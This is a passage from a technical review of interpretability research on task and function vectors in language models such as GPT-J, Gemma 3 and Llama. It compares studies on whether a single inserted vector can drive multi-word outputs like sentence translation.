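The averages are about 57% for antonyms and 40% for French, close to the 48.2% and 44.7% that the same vectors scored on bare prompts. GPT-J almost never produces these words without the vectors, so the vectors do work in running text. This test is harder than first-token accuracy because the model has to write the whole word, but easier because the word may come a few tokens late. For capitals, Todd and colleagues allowed ten tokens, and the vector raised the share of correct completions from 4–23%, depending on the opening, to 57–72%.

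The five-token limit may partly explain the low French score for "When I think of x, I usually". GPT-J has to write a verb such as "think of" before the answer, which uses up some of the tokens. The past-tense and plural vectors also did worst with this opening, at 16.1% and 36.0%. Antonyms did well with it, though, so the limit can't be the whole explanation.

These percentages cover only a single word, and the only evidence about the text after it is a handful of printed completions. In the most striking one, the prompt was "The word 'link' can be understood as a synonym for". With the English-French vector, GPT-J wrote "lien" and then continued in French with "and the word 'lien' can be understood as a synonym of 'lien'" (translated here). The vector came from pairs of single words, yet the model went on to translate the sentence around the test word. The completion for "knight" also continued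 in French.

Only two of the six English-French completions that Todd and colleagues print, those for "link" and "knight", continue in French for more than a few words. After "readers", GPT-J supplied "lecteurs" and then began a new English sentence. After "sky", it wrote "ciel" and added "in français". The English-Spanish vector produced some mixtures of English and Spanish, such as "When I pense sobre" after a sentence about shoes. Even adding the same vector at every step did not reliably keep the output in one language.

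Some completions also fit the prediction about repetition. The one for "link" gives "lien" as a synonym of "lien", and with the vector for capitals, a completion about Saint Lucia ends by repeating that it is a very beautiful city. But GPT-J tends to repeat itself even without a vector, as some control completions show.

These completions are anecdotal evidence, since Todd and colleagues chose them as illustrations and did not count how often the model translated the surrounding sentence. They also didn't run the same openings with the vector inserted only once. A French clause after "lien" could come from the repeated insertion, from the altered keys and values, or from the French word already in the text.

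### Several answers from one insertion

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) ran a more systematic test in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*. They used the 4-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3 and repeated the main experiments on three Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They followed the method of Hendel and colleagues, including the dummy query, but used the last colon of the prompt in place of the arrow. They overwrote the state at that colon once, and the model generated the rest by itself.

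For each task and model, they used 50 queries to choose the layer and tested the vector on the rest, more than 400 for most tasks. An answer counted only if it matched the expected string exactly, so every token had to be correct. This may mark valid translations and antonyms as wrong, since several answers may be right, but the same rule applied to the runs with demonstrations.

Besides 14 tasks with short answers, there were ten with longer answers and six that mixed different tasks. Some examples:

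| Task | Input | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| Three antonyms | fall, everybody, intact | rise, nobody, broken |
| First and last word | white, house, wallet | white, wallet |
| Reverse a list | donut, sad, who | who, sad, donut |
| Shift a list | piano, cougar, jackfruit | cougar, jackfruit, piano |
| French, then antonym | liberal, continue | libéral, stop |
| Antonym, then capital, then French | upper, Greece, artists | lower, Athens, artistes |

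The vectors did substantially worse on the longer and mixed tasks than on the short ones. The overall score for the longer tasks averages over all the words in the answer, which can be misleading. A vector that always produced the first of three antonyms and never the other two would score 33%, the same as one that produced each a third of the time.

Li and colleagues therefore also plotted accuracy for each word in turn, using only queries that the model answers perfectly with eight demonstrations. Without this restriction, a fall in accuracy might just mean that later words are harder. Accuracy still declined over the output in many tasks, in both families of models, though the size of the decline varied a great deal. In some tasks that repeat one operation or rearrange a list, the model continued correctly after the single insertion, but in others it produced only the first answer. The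 failure to continue was clearest in the mixed tasks, where every model did the first task but did not go on to the next.

A model may complete some list tasks correctly even if the vector's effect doesn't last past the first token. To shift "piano, cougar, jackfruit", for example, the model has to start with "cougar". Since "jackfruit" follows "cougar" in the input, induction heads could produce the next answer by copying, without help from the vector. Giving three antonyms is a better test, because the answer "rise" doesn't indicate the opposite of "everybody", and the text shows at most that the answers so far have been opposites.

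Translating a sentence is like producing three antonyms in a row in that one task applies throughout, but each word of a sentence depends on the others, so the text helps more. Li and colleagues include translation only as a short task and as part of mixed tasks. They don't test several translations in a row, which would have been the natural next step for this question. They caution that their results may not carry over to natural language, where a task often can't be split cleanly into independent parts.

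### Why the later answers fail

In a mixed task, the state at the colon may not contain the later tasks, or the model may be unable to use them when it reaches them. To find out which, Li and colleagues intervened at the commas between answers. A comma comes just before each later answer, as the colon does before the first. They copied the state at either the colon or the matching comma in a prompt with demonstrations, then used it to replace the state at the comma in a prompt without demonstrations.

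| Model | Next answer correct, state from colon | Next answer correct, state from matching comma | Remaining answers correct, state from matching comma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.4% | 45.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.4% | 29.5% | 0.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.3% | 41.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.3% | 19.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.1% | 29.3% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.4% | 24.8% | 1.6% |

With the state from the matching comma, the models got the next answer right 20 to 46% of the time and almost never got any other answer right. So the model forms a usable representation of a later task just before answering it, and that representation mostly affects only that answer. The state from the colon doesn't help at the comma, presumably because it encodes the first task.

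The comma results are still lower than those for the same tasks on their own. Li and colleagues suggest that the full representation of a later task is spread over the colon and the comma. The colon seems to hold some information about what follows. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, the vectors for a single antonym, for three antonyms and for an antonym that begins a mixed task are similar but distinguishable, though part of this difference may just reflect the vocabulary of the later tasks.

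Li and colleagues conclude that controlling a model may require reinserting a representation wherever a new subtask starts, which would be a compromise between inserting it once and inserting it at every token. This is easy to do in a comma-separated list. The sentence "Les voitures vertes étaient garées dehors" has no obvious place to reinsert it, but may not need one if the model treats the translation as one task.

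### Short tasks that did not transfer

Vectors worked poorly even on some one-word tasks. Two of the 14 short tasks tested on Gemma 3 were to count the colours or the fruits in a list of three words, so the answer for "snake, gold, indigo" was "two" when counting colours. The models got much better at counting with more demonstrations. But in all three model sizes, vectors from prompts with 32 demonstrations recovered less than half of the accuracy that the demonstrations gave. On the other 12 tasks, vectors from longer prompts worked better, and the ratio of their accuracy to that of the demonstrations stayed fairly stable.

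Counting requires the model to keep track of a running result, and Li and colleagues suggest that the model may not compress this process into the state at one token. Alternatively, the state may contain what is needed, but inserting it fails to restart the process. Overwriting could also have erased partial results at the colon, but this can't fully explain the failure, because function vectors, which add to the state without erasing anything, also did poorly on the same tasks. One vector may also be limited in what it can hold, since *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that a task vector is a linear combination of the demonstrations.

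If the problem is keeping track, it matters for sentence translation, because the model has to track which parts of the source it has already covered. But the comparison with counting colours is loose, because a model that is translating can use the words it has already written to track its progress, while a model that is counting has to finish the count before it writes anything.

The Qwen3 models also failed on the counting tasks and on English-French word translation. In all three sizes, the vectors recovered less than half of the accuracy the models reached with 32 demonstrations. So in some recent models, a single insertion can be inadequate even when the output is only one French word.

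The results depend on the method too. Li and colleagues extracted function vectors separately for each task, using 16 to 64 heads depending on the size of the Qwen3 model. They again found that the vectors supported only a limited stretch of output when the task consisted of independent parts. In Gemma 3, they could not get function vectors to work on prompts without demonstrations. They suspect that the residual stream in these models grows so large that an added vector needs scaling up. Lasnier and colleagues did steer Gemma 3 with the average outputs of attention heads, but they used their more intensive schedule. Li and colleagues' failure was therefore probably due to how they added the vector rather than a lack of task information in the heads.

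### Recognizable is not the same as usable

Results from Li and colleagues suggest that traces of a task in the residual stream at the 20th token would not be reliable evidence that the task is still active there. They trained linear classifiers to identify which of the 14 short tasks a prompt demonstrated, using only the state at one formatting token, such as "Q", "A" or a line break. These tokens are the same in every prompt, yet the classifiers were almost perfect on all of them, compared with about 7% accuracy for guessing. Accuracy stayed high for nine list tasks that share a vocabulary, so the classifiers were not just picking up on different words.

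But when Li and colleagues copied the states at these tokens into prompts without demonstrations, accuracy was close to zero on most tasks. There were partial exceptions, such as picking the first of five words, where the first token of the answer is also the first token of the input. Only the state at the colon just before the answer worked reliably.

The signal that identifies the task is related to the signal that makes the model perform it. In the largest Gemma, classifiers trained only on the other formatting tokens still identified the task at the last colon, perfectly for most tasks and about 75 to 80% of the time for list operations, where chance was 3 to 6%. So the last colon carries the same task information as the other formatting tokens, plus something that makes the model act on it.

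One can test whether an inserted vector still has an effect halfway through a translation by giving the model the same partial translation with and without the altered state at the last prompt token, and comparing its next-token predictions. This is more direct than using a classifier to detect "English to French" at that point, which would not show that the vector still has an effect.

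## How much of a task one vector can hold

Many of the failures so far involve tasks with several parts, such as giving an antonym and then a capital. One explanation is that a single vector is too small for a complex task. In a model the size of GPT-J, the vector has 4,096 numbers, whatever the task. If size is the problem, one vector seems unlikely to work for sentence translation, which draws on a whole dictionary and grammar, though the vector may not have to contain the dictionary itself.

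### Containing a mapping or selecting one

Suppose the demonstrations use a code in which "cat" becomes "lamp" and "tree" becomes "seven". The model cannot have learned this code in training, so a vector that replaces the demonstrations has to contain every word pair in the code. The model's weights already contain the French for "cat", so a vector for translation into French only has to select that existing ability.

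The distinction between recognizing a familiar task and learning a new one is older than task vectors. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reports that random answers in the demonstrations lowered performance only slightly, and suggests that demonstrations mostly help a model locate a task it learned in pretraining. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) tests learning separately from recognition. It replaces meaningful labels with arbitrary symbols, assigned at random for each prompt, so the model can't get the labels from pretraining.

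A vector can hold a new mapping in some models. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes small transformers trained from scratch on linear regression, where each prompt demonstrates a different random function. With only the inserted vector to identify the function, a model reached a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for random predictions. But these functions are small, since ten numbers are enough to specify a rule that multiplies each of ten inputs by its own coefficient and adds the results.

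### A vector as one demonstration

Dong, Jiang and colleagues, in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue that one vector can hold very little. They conjecture that a task vector acts like a single demonstration that stands in for all the original ones. In their 2025 version, this single demonstration is a linear combination of the originals. In the 2026 conference version, they say more loosely that the vector encodes one demonstration distilled from the originals.

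The argument starts from a simplified model called a linear transformer, whose attention weights are plain dot products without the exponential. The task is to predict $y = Wx$, where $W$ is a matrix that changes from prompt to prompt. Earlier work had found that the best single layer for this task computes, up to a constant,

$$\hat{y} = W'x, \qquad W' = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i^\top$$

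Each term $y_i x_i^\top$ maps the query $x$ to the answer $y_i$ scaled by the dot product of $x_i$ and $x$. The prediction is therefore a sum of the demonstrated answers, each weighted by how closely its question resembles the query. With many varied demonstrations, $W'$ comes close to the true $W$.

Dong and colleagues then put an empty token between each question and its answer, to play the part of the arrow. They prove that training has stationary points, where it could settle, with a particular structure. The first layer joins each question to its answer and also writes a weighted sum of all the demonstrations at each arrow. The weights that their models learned matched this structure. A researcher who copies the state at the last arrow into a prompt without demonstrations therefore gives the model one merged demonstration, with question $x_{tv} = \sum_i \beta_i x_i$ and answer $y_{tv}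 = \sum_i \beta_i y_i$. The model's estimate becomes

$$W' = y_{tv}\, x_{tv}^\top$$

This is a rank-one matrix. It sends every input to a multiple of $y_{tv}$, because the input affects only the number in front.

A two-dimensional example shows what is lost. Let "cat" be (1, 0) and "chat" be (0, 1), and let the task be to translate in both directions, so that "cat" becomes "chat" and "chat" becomes "cat". With the two demonstrations kept apart, and leaving out the factor $1/n$, the estimate is

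$$\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

which swaps the two words correctly. If the demonstrations are merged with equal weights, both the question and the answer become (1, 1), and the estimate is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

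This matrix sends both words to (1, 1), an even blend of "cat" and "chat". Changing the weights doesn't help, because every output of a rank-one matrix lies on the same line, and these two words lie on different lines.

A rank-one matrix $W$ can swap $x$ and $y$ only if $y = x$ or $y = -x$. Both are outputs of the matrix, so they lie on the same line and $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Then $x = Wy = cWx = cy = c^2x$, so $c$ is 1 or −1. The conjecture therefore predicts that task vectors fail on two-way tasks other than copying. Antonyms may also be an exception, if a word's opposite is something like its negative.

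### Two-way tasks in a real model

Dong and colleagues tested this on Llama-7B with ten demonstrations. For each two-way task, they mixed demonstrations of both directions. The correct answer is always clear from the query. For example, an English word should be translated into French and a French word into English.

| Task | One way: demonstrations | One way: vector | Reverse: demonstrations | Reverse: vector | Two-way: demonstrations | Two-way: vector |
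|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 100% | 91% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 55% |
| English-French | 83% | 84% | 82% | 70% | 54% | 35% |
| English-Italian | 84% | 78% | 82% | 74% | 70% | 47% |
| English-Spanish | 92% | 88% | 89% | 75% | 64% | 43% |
| Present to past | 98% | 91% | 99% | 96% | 52% | 33% |
| Singular to plural | 88% | 78% | 94% | 89% | 76% | 51% |
| Copy a letter | | | | | 100% | 98% |
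| Antonym | | | | | 83% | 73% |

The results fit the prediction, most clearly for letter case. The model makes no errors with demonstrations, but with a vector it often gives the right letter in the wrong case. The translation results are harder to interpret because two-way translation is difficult for Llama-7B even with demonstrations. In two-way English-French translation, the vector recovers about two-thirds of the accuracy that demonstrations give, compared with all of it in the one-way task.

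Taken literally, however, the rank argument predicts far too many failures. If every output were a multiple of one direction, no vector could make the model turn both "cat" into "chat" and "dog" into "chien". One-way translation, on which the vector scores 84%, would fail as badly as two-way translation. Copying would fail too, since a matrix that copies many independent letters needs a rank as high as the number of letters. The rest of the model must therefore supply the difference between "cat" and "dog".

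More plausibly, the vector carries only the direction of the task, such as "into French" or "into upper case", and the model's weights supply the word or letter. This would explain why the letter is often right when the case is wrong. In a two-way task, the direction depends on the query, and a blend of "into French" and "into English" doesn't specify which to use. The rank argument may therefore hold for the choice of direction without limiting how many words the model can translate.

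If one vector can't hold enough of a task, using several should raise accuracy. Dong and colleagues gave Llama-13B prompts with one to four demonstrations and replaced the state at every arrow, instead of only the last, with a different task vector. On two-way tasks, this raised accuracy over a single vector by between 1.3 and 2.1 percentage points, with an increase from 70.4% to 72.5% for four demonstrations. On one-way translation, the extra vectors slightly lowered accuracy in three of the four settings. Most of these differences are about as large as the variation between trials. The small gains are weak support for a capacity limit, although each vector came from mixed demonstrations, so they may all have contained much the same blend.

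The same experiment shows that the vector is at least as useful as an unusually good demonstration. On translation tasks, a vector without any demonstrations scored 73.5%, compared with 57.8% for one ordinary demonstration.

### How the demonstrations combine

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, measured directly whether demonstrations add up in real models, mainly Gemma-2-2B. They blocked attention so that the last token could draw on only one demonstration and the query, and computed a function vector from that restricted run. After doing this for each demonstration in turn, they fitted the function vector of the full prompt as a weighted sum:

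$$v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

Each weight $w_i$ depends on its demonstration's position and is the same for every prompt in a batch. The average cosine similarity between the sum and the true vector was at least 0.925 (1 would mean the same direction), and the sum accounted for at least 87.5% of the variance on average. The reconstructed vectors also had most of the effect of the originals when inserted into prompts without demonstrations.

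The model gives more weight to demonstrations that make the task clear. "Go → went", for instance, fits only the past tense, while "cut → cut" also fits plain copying. Wang and colleagues tested prompts with ten past-tense demonstrations, three of them unambiguous, and found that the function-vector heads gave those three 61% of their attention to demonstrations. When the researchers prevented the demonstrations from exchanging information, the share fell to 32%, close to the 30% expected from an even split.

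These results support a linear combination but not the claim that the vector has to contain the mapping. The linear-regression theory gives more weight to demonstrations whose questions resemble the query, but Wang and colleagues found that more weight goes to those that reveal which task is meant. They also show that a simple theoretical model with a fixed list of possible tasks produces function vectors that are weighted sums of this kind. In that model, adding up demonstrations is like adding up evidence for one task on the list, which is a form of selection. They tested only simple tasks with discrete answers, so it is unknown whether whole sentence pairs add up in the same way.

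### Three thousand everyday tasks

Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025) tested a much wider range of tasks in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, later presented at an ACL 2026 student workshop. They built QuiteAFew, a dataset of 3,096 tasks that include classifying topics, rewriting sentences and translating text, from Alpaca, a collection of instructions with model-written answers. A language model selected the instructions that allowed at least 30 different inputs and had checkable answers. Two language models then wrote at least 30 input-output pairs for each.

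For each test, they extracted a task vector from Llama-3-8B using seven input-output pairs, as Hendel and colleagues had done. They inserted it once into a prompt that contained only an eighth input and let the model write a complete answer. They repeated this ten times per task with different pairs.

Many of these tasks have no single correct answer, so Tikhonov and colleagues had a language model grade the outputs. They gave it the instruction, the input, the expected answer and the output, and it scored format and correctness separately, each from 0 to 10. A wrong label in a classification task could still get a high format score, while an output that repeated the input got 0 for correctness. The scores depend on the grading model's biases and can't be compared with accuracy or translation metrics.

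On a random sample of 1,000 tasks, vectors worked best around layer 15 of 32, but the average correctness there was still below 3 out of 10. Tasks that began with "convert", "classify" or "analyze" had a clear peak at that layer, while the layer made little difference for tasks that began with "edit" or "describe". On the full dataset, the vectors beat prompts without demonstrations but fell well short of prompts with them. Their format scores were consistently higher than their correctness scores, because the model often gave the right kind of answer without getting it right, as with the capital cities in GPT-2 small.

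One of the successes that Tikhonov and colleagues print is a French translation of "The novel explores the complexities of human relationships in a dystopian future". Without a vector, Llama-3-8B paraphrased the sentence in English. With one, it wrote "Ce livre explore les complexités des relations humaines dans un futur dystopique", which is fluent and correct apart from "book" for "novel". Given demonstrations instead, it wrote almost the same sentence, with "Le roman". The example shows that one vector, inserted once, can be enough to produce a twelve-word translation. It was chosen to illustrate tasks on which vectors do well, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

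Some shorter and apparently easier tasks failed. When the model was given demonstrations and asked to categorize "Banana, Pen, Shark" by type, it labelled each item, starting with "Banana: Fruit". With the vector, it only listed the three items in different orders. On a task to mark the part of speech of each word, the vector made the model repeat the sentence. Length can't explain these failures, since the French sentence is longer than the list of items. Both failed tasks require a label next to each item, a layout the model has to get from the demonstrations.

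### One vector for each step

To find out why complex tasks fail, Tikhonov and colleagues built one with clearly separate steps. The input describes a car for sale, and the output is a JSON record with the fields colour, city and model, in that order. The description also mentions the price, power, mileage and other details, so the model can tell which fields to use only from the demonstrations.

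They compared the usual vector from the last arrow with "sub-task vectors", states taken from inside the last demonstration's answer. To predict a city, for example, they took the state at the punctuation just before the city in the demonstration and inserted it at the same place in the new record. The table shows the average probability of the correct next token over 100 descriptions.

| Token to predict | No vector | One vector at the arrow | Sub-task vectors |
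|---|---|---|---|
| Field name "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| Field name "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Field name "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The single vector made almost no difference. The sub-task vectors helped at every step. The field names are the same in every record, so their gains could come from an inserted state that simply contains the next word. The gains for the values are more informative, because a state that preceded "green" in the demonstration raised the probability of "red" for a red car. The state therefore carried something like "the colour comes next", and the model had to find the colour on its own.

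Tikhonov and colleagues conclude that complex tasks rely on several vectors spread over the output, much as Li and colleagues found for lists of mixed tasks. This doesn't prove that one vector is too small, because the model may leave the later steps out of the state at the arrow and look them up in the demonstrations when it needs them. The result also comes from one model and one layer. Translation differs in an important way, because a model that knows French needs no field list to translate. The choice of fields here is arbitrary, so a vector at the arrow would have had to contain it.

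### Attempts to widen the vector

Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, replaced the single function vector with one vector for each layer. Each is a weighted sum of the average outputs of that layer's heads:

$$v_\ell = \sum_j \omega_{\ell j}\, \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

In GPT-J this gives 28 vectors and 448 weights $\omega_{\ell j}$. The weights were trained separately for each task, on prompts with shuffled answers, to raise the probability of the correct answer while the model stayed fixed. The table shows accuracy over all queries on prompts without demonstrations.

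| Task (GPT-J) | Function vector | One vector per layer, no trained weights | One vector per layer, trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 35.2% | 46.4% | 53.5% |
| English-French | 23.4% | 40.2% | 53.5% |
| English-Spanish | 9.0% | 16.5% | 20.7% |
| Synonym | 2.7% | 14.2% | 18.8% |
| Sentiment | 0.0% | 4.8% | 10.9% |

The middle column comes from an earlier method, in-context vectors, which uses differences between layer states instead of head outputs. It achieves more than half of the improvement on English-French, so much of the benefit probably comes from inserting a vector at every layer. The 448 trained weights add the rest. They are far too few to store a dictionary, so they must help GPT-J make better use of the French it already knows. All the language tasks had single-token answers, so these results don't show whether wider vectors help with longer outputs.

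Another approach is to train the vector. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, found that trained vectors were more accurate than extracted ones and worked at arbitrary layers and positions. So when an extracted vector fails, a different vector of the same size may succeed. The comparison is limited because training can put information into a vector that the model would never have stored there from a prompt.

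In *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tried a task that looks more demanding, labelling a sentence with all the emotions it expresses. They used five languages and two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. English vectors raised Qwen's macro-F1 score on English sentences from 36.4 to 53.7, compared with 66.6 for five demonstrations. Macro-F1 balances missed labels against false ones and runs from 0 to 100. In a harder version, the prompt also included irrelevant labels such as colours. For "My heart dropped and I just replied 'No'", Qwen's output was "yellow" without a vector and "fear" with one.

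Todd and colleagues found almost no effect on sentiment when they inserted a vector at one layer. Xue and colleagues likewise got limited gains when the selected heads spanned only one or two layers, and much larger gains when they spanned more. But the number of heads grew along with the number of layers, so it isn't clear which produced the larger gains.

The multiple labels are also a weaker test than they seem, because Xue and colleagues scored only the first generated token on prompts without demonstrations. For one sentence that expressed both anger and fear, the scored answer was "anger". The vector may have selected emotion detection without conveying that several labels were wanted. Xue and colleagues say that their findings may not extend to translation, and warn that steering throughout a long output could damage its quality.

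### Which kind of vector translation needs

The vectors also work on words outside the demonstrations, so the vocabulary must come from the model's weights. Grammar probably does too, since a model that can translate "The green cars were parked outside" when instructed can already place "vertes" correctly without the vector. So the vector probably doesn't have to contain English-French translation itself, which the rank argument would rule out.

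A longer sentence therefore doesn't necessarily need a larger vector. The signal that selects translation into French could be the same for five words and for fifty, though its influence may fade as the model generates more tokens. One vector may still not be enough, because specifying the target language and preserving the meaning may require separate signals.

The most direct way to test whether a vector contains word pairs or only selects a task would be to use an invented dictionary. Researchers could pair each English word with a random French one, such as "cat" with "fenêtre" (window), and extract a vector from prompts that include these pairs. They could then insert it while querying "cat" with no demonstrations. The model would answer "fenêtre" if the vector contains the pairs, but "chat" or some other French word if it only selects French. Researchers could measure how much a vector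 holds by adding pairs until the answers fail. With ordinary translation, they could compare words from the demonstrations with new words of similar difficulty. The model should do better on the demonstrated words if the vector contains pairs, and about equally well on both groups if it only selects a task.

If the vector selects an ability the model already has, the quality of sentence translations produced with it should vary across languages and sentence types in the same way as when the model is instructed to translate. If quality drops much more on complex sentences with the vector than with the instruction, either the vector is missing something or its effect fades as the model generates the translation. Inserting the vector again at each token would help distinguish these two explanations.

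Some translation demonstrations contain information that the model's weights lack, such as a company's practice of always translating "customer" as "membre". *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) proposes judging a vector by how closely the model's output probabilities match its probabilities when given demonstrations, instead of by accuracy alone. That comparison could reveal a vector that produces good French but loses the company's vocabulary. If vectors mainly select a task the model already knows, "membre" should be much less likely with the vector than with the demonstrations, even when the rest of the translation is just as good.

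## Vectors taken from word pairs, applied to sentences

If a translation vector mainly selects an ability the model already has, a vector taken from English-French word pairs could select "translate into French", "translate" without any particular language, or "write French" without any particular meaning. A one-word test that checks only the French answer can't easily separate the first two, but the difference between them is large for a whole sentence.

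### The heads that translate words

In *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads in Llama-2-7B that word translation depends on. Their prompts name both languages, as in "English: flower - 中文:", where 中文 means "Chinese". For comparison, they replaced the target language with "Nothing". To isolate each head's effect, they used path patching, a variant of activation patching. They ran the normal prompt, replaced one head's output with its output from the "Nothing" prompt while holding the other components at their usual values, and measured how much the score of the correct word changed.

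Fewer than 5% of Llama-2-7B's 1,024 heads, or about 50 at most, changed the score by more than 1%. These heads are mainly in layers 12 to 20 and the last two layers. When Zhang and colleagues disabled them one after another, accuracy on English-Chinese words fell steeply. Disabling random heads changed accuracy by no more than 2%.

Zhang and colleagues sorted the important heads by what each one attends to at the end of the prompt. Source heads attend to the word to be translated. Indicator heads attend to tokens that mark the task as translation, such as the language names and the colon. Positional heads attend mostly to neighbouring tokens, and the researchers suggest that these heads track context and grammatical agreement. Single-word translation can hardly test this last role, because a French adjective like "vert" only has to agree with something when it modifies a noun.

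The "Nothing" prompt removes the target language, so a head that carries only the output language can count as important, which it could not with the shuffled demonstrations that Todd and colleagues used.

The heads important for word translation were largely the same across language pairs. Translation directions with the same source or target language shared over 60% of them, and opposite directions, such as Chinese-English and English-Chinese, shared over 70%.

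Zhang and colleagues also have some evidence that these heads matter for sentences. They trained only the heads they had found with English-Chinese words, then tested the model on standard translation test sets for other languages. BLEU for English-Czech rose from 4.4 to 20.8, slightly more than the 20.2 from training the whole model. But training the same number of random heads gave 15.8, about 70% of the gain. Choosing the heads from the word experiments therefore helped, but most of the improvement didn't depend on it.

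### Where the language and the meaning come in

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, studied when a model determines the language of its output and when it determines the meaning. They gave Llama-2-7B two translation prompts, each with five demonstrations. The first was to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the second was to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. One layer at a time, they copied the state at the last token of the first prompt into the same place in the second and checked which word became likely.

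| Layer of the copied state | Likely output | What the copied state changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese | Nothing |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian ("limone") | The language |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian ("libro") | The language and the meaning |

In the middle rows, the state already encodes the output language but not yet the word. Copying it is much like inserting a task vector as Hendel and colleagues do, and here the vector clearly specifies translation into Italian. A whole state from the right layers is therefore specific to one language.

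The meaning can also change while the language stays the same. When Dumas and colleagues instead copied the states at the last token of the source word, from a chosen layer up to the top of the model, the output was "book" in Chinese. This worked as long as they started at layer 15 or below.

There are two ways to explain this. The model might represent a word's meaning separately from its language, and so need only one procedure per output language to put the meaning into words. Or it might represent "French lemon" as a single unit, and so need a separate procedure for each pair of input and output languages. With ten languages, the first explanation requires 10 procedures and the second requires 90.

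To decide between them, Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for one concept over five prompts with different input and output languages. If the state for concept $C$ in language $\ell_i$ is a sum $z_C + z_{\ell_i}$, the average is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

Averaging states from prompts in different languages preserves the concept but blends the languages. The correct Chinese word became more likely with this average than with a state from a single prompt. If concept and language were a single unit, the model should not have been able to translate the average. Averaging over several prompts in the same pair of languages did not help, so the benefit came from mixing languages. Dumas and colleagues found the same improvement in several other models, including Llama-2-70B and Mistral 7B, though only with simple,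 picturable concepts.

These results concern only the first token, such as "nu" for "nuage" (cloud), but Dumas and colleagues also tested a longer output. They showed the model a few words with definitions, such as "apple" with "Fruit with red or yellow or green skin", and ended with a new word. At the last token of that word, they overwrote the state in every layer with the averaged state for a different concept. The model then wrote a definition of the inserted concept. These definitions were about as similar to dictionary definitions as those from an ordinary prompt, or more similar. Information inserted at one position can thus guide a whole phrase. However, the inserted state supplied only the concept to define, while the demonstrations that supplied the task remained in the prompt and were available at every step.

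### One vector, ten languages

So a translation vector might encode an output language, an instruction to express the source word's meaning in some other language, or both. Laiyk and colleagues (first version, April 2026) tested this with three small multilingual models of two to three billion parameters: Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Cohere's Tiny Aya. They extracted function vectors using Todd and colleagues' method and the same word lists, which have about 5,000 pairs each for English-French, English-German and English-Spanish. Each vector came from a single one of these directions.

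The test set was 120 other English words with translations into ten languages. Besides French, German and Spanish, these were Italian, Portuguese, Russian, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Hindi. For each word and language, they compared the rank of the correct translation's first token with and without the vector:

$$\Delta\mathrm{rank} = \mathrm{rank}_{\text{without}} - \mathrm{rank}_{\text{with}}$$

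A positive number means that the token moved up. On average, the correct token moved up in all ten languages, whichever of the three directions the vector came from. For example, the English-French vector also moved the correct token up in Hindi and Japanese. Inserting the vector in the middle layers produced the largest gains.

Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Japanese and Chinese gained the most places, but their tokens start much further down the list, so this doesn't show that the vector works better for them. A Hindi token that climbs from rank 900 to 40 gains 860 places, while a French one that climbs from 30 to 2 gains 28 but ends up far closer to being the model's answer. A few words can also change the averages substantially. If one word out of 120 climbs from rank 50,000 to 10,000, it adds 333 places to the mean.

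The individual tokens are easier to interpret. For "fridge" in Gemma-2-2B, the tokens that gained the most probability from a single vector include "refrigerador", "réfrigérateur", "Kühlschrank" and the Chinese word for fridge. For "homework" in Tiny Aya, the top tokens include the Spanish "tarea" and "trabajo", the French "devoirs" and "travail", and pieces of Russian words.

English words gained as well. In all eight Gemma examples in Laiyk and colleagues' appendix, the token with the largest gain is an English word, although "program" and "restaurant" are also words in other languages. For "spoon" it is "spoon" itself, and for "fridge" it is "refrigerator". This may explain why a function vector from heads chosen by patching scored zero on English-French when Adler and colleagues tested it on the same model. A vector that raises every word with the right meaning, including the English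 one, can greatly improve the rank of "cuillère" without putting it first.

### Shared heads and a shared direction

One reason a vector from English-French pairs can help with Hindi is that the three vectors come from mostly the same heads. Of the ten heads selected for each translation direction, six to eight were common to all three, depending on the model. In a model with a few hundred heads, three random sets of ten would almost never share even one. This agrees with the overlap that Zhang and colleagues found by a different method. But all three directions go from English to a Western European language, so the overlap might be smaller for vectors from pairs such as Arabic-Japanese.

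Laiyk and colleagues also tested whether the model relies on the vector's direction when it translates. They removed it from the residual stream:

$$\tilde{h} = h - (h \cdot u)\,u, \qquad u = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

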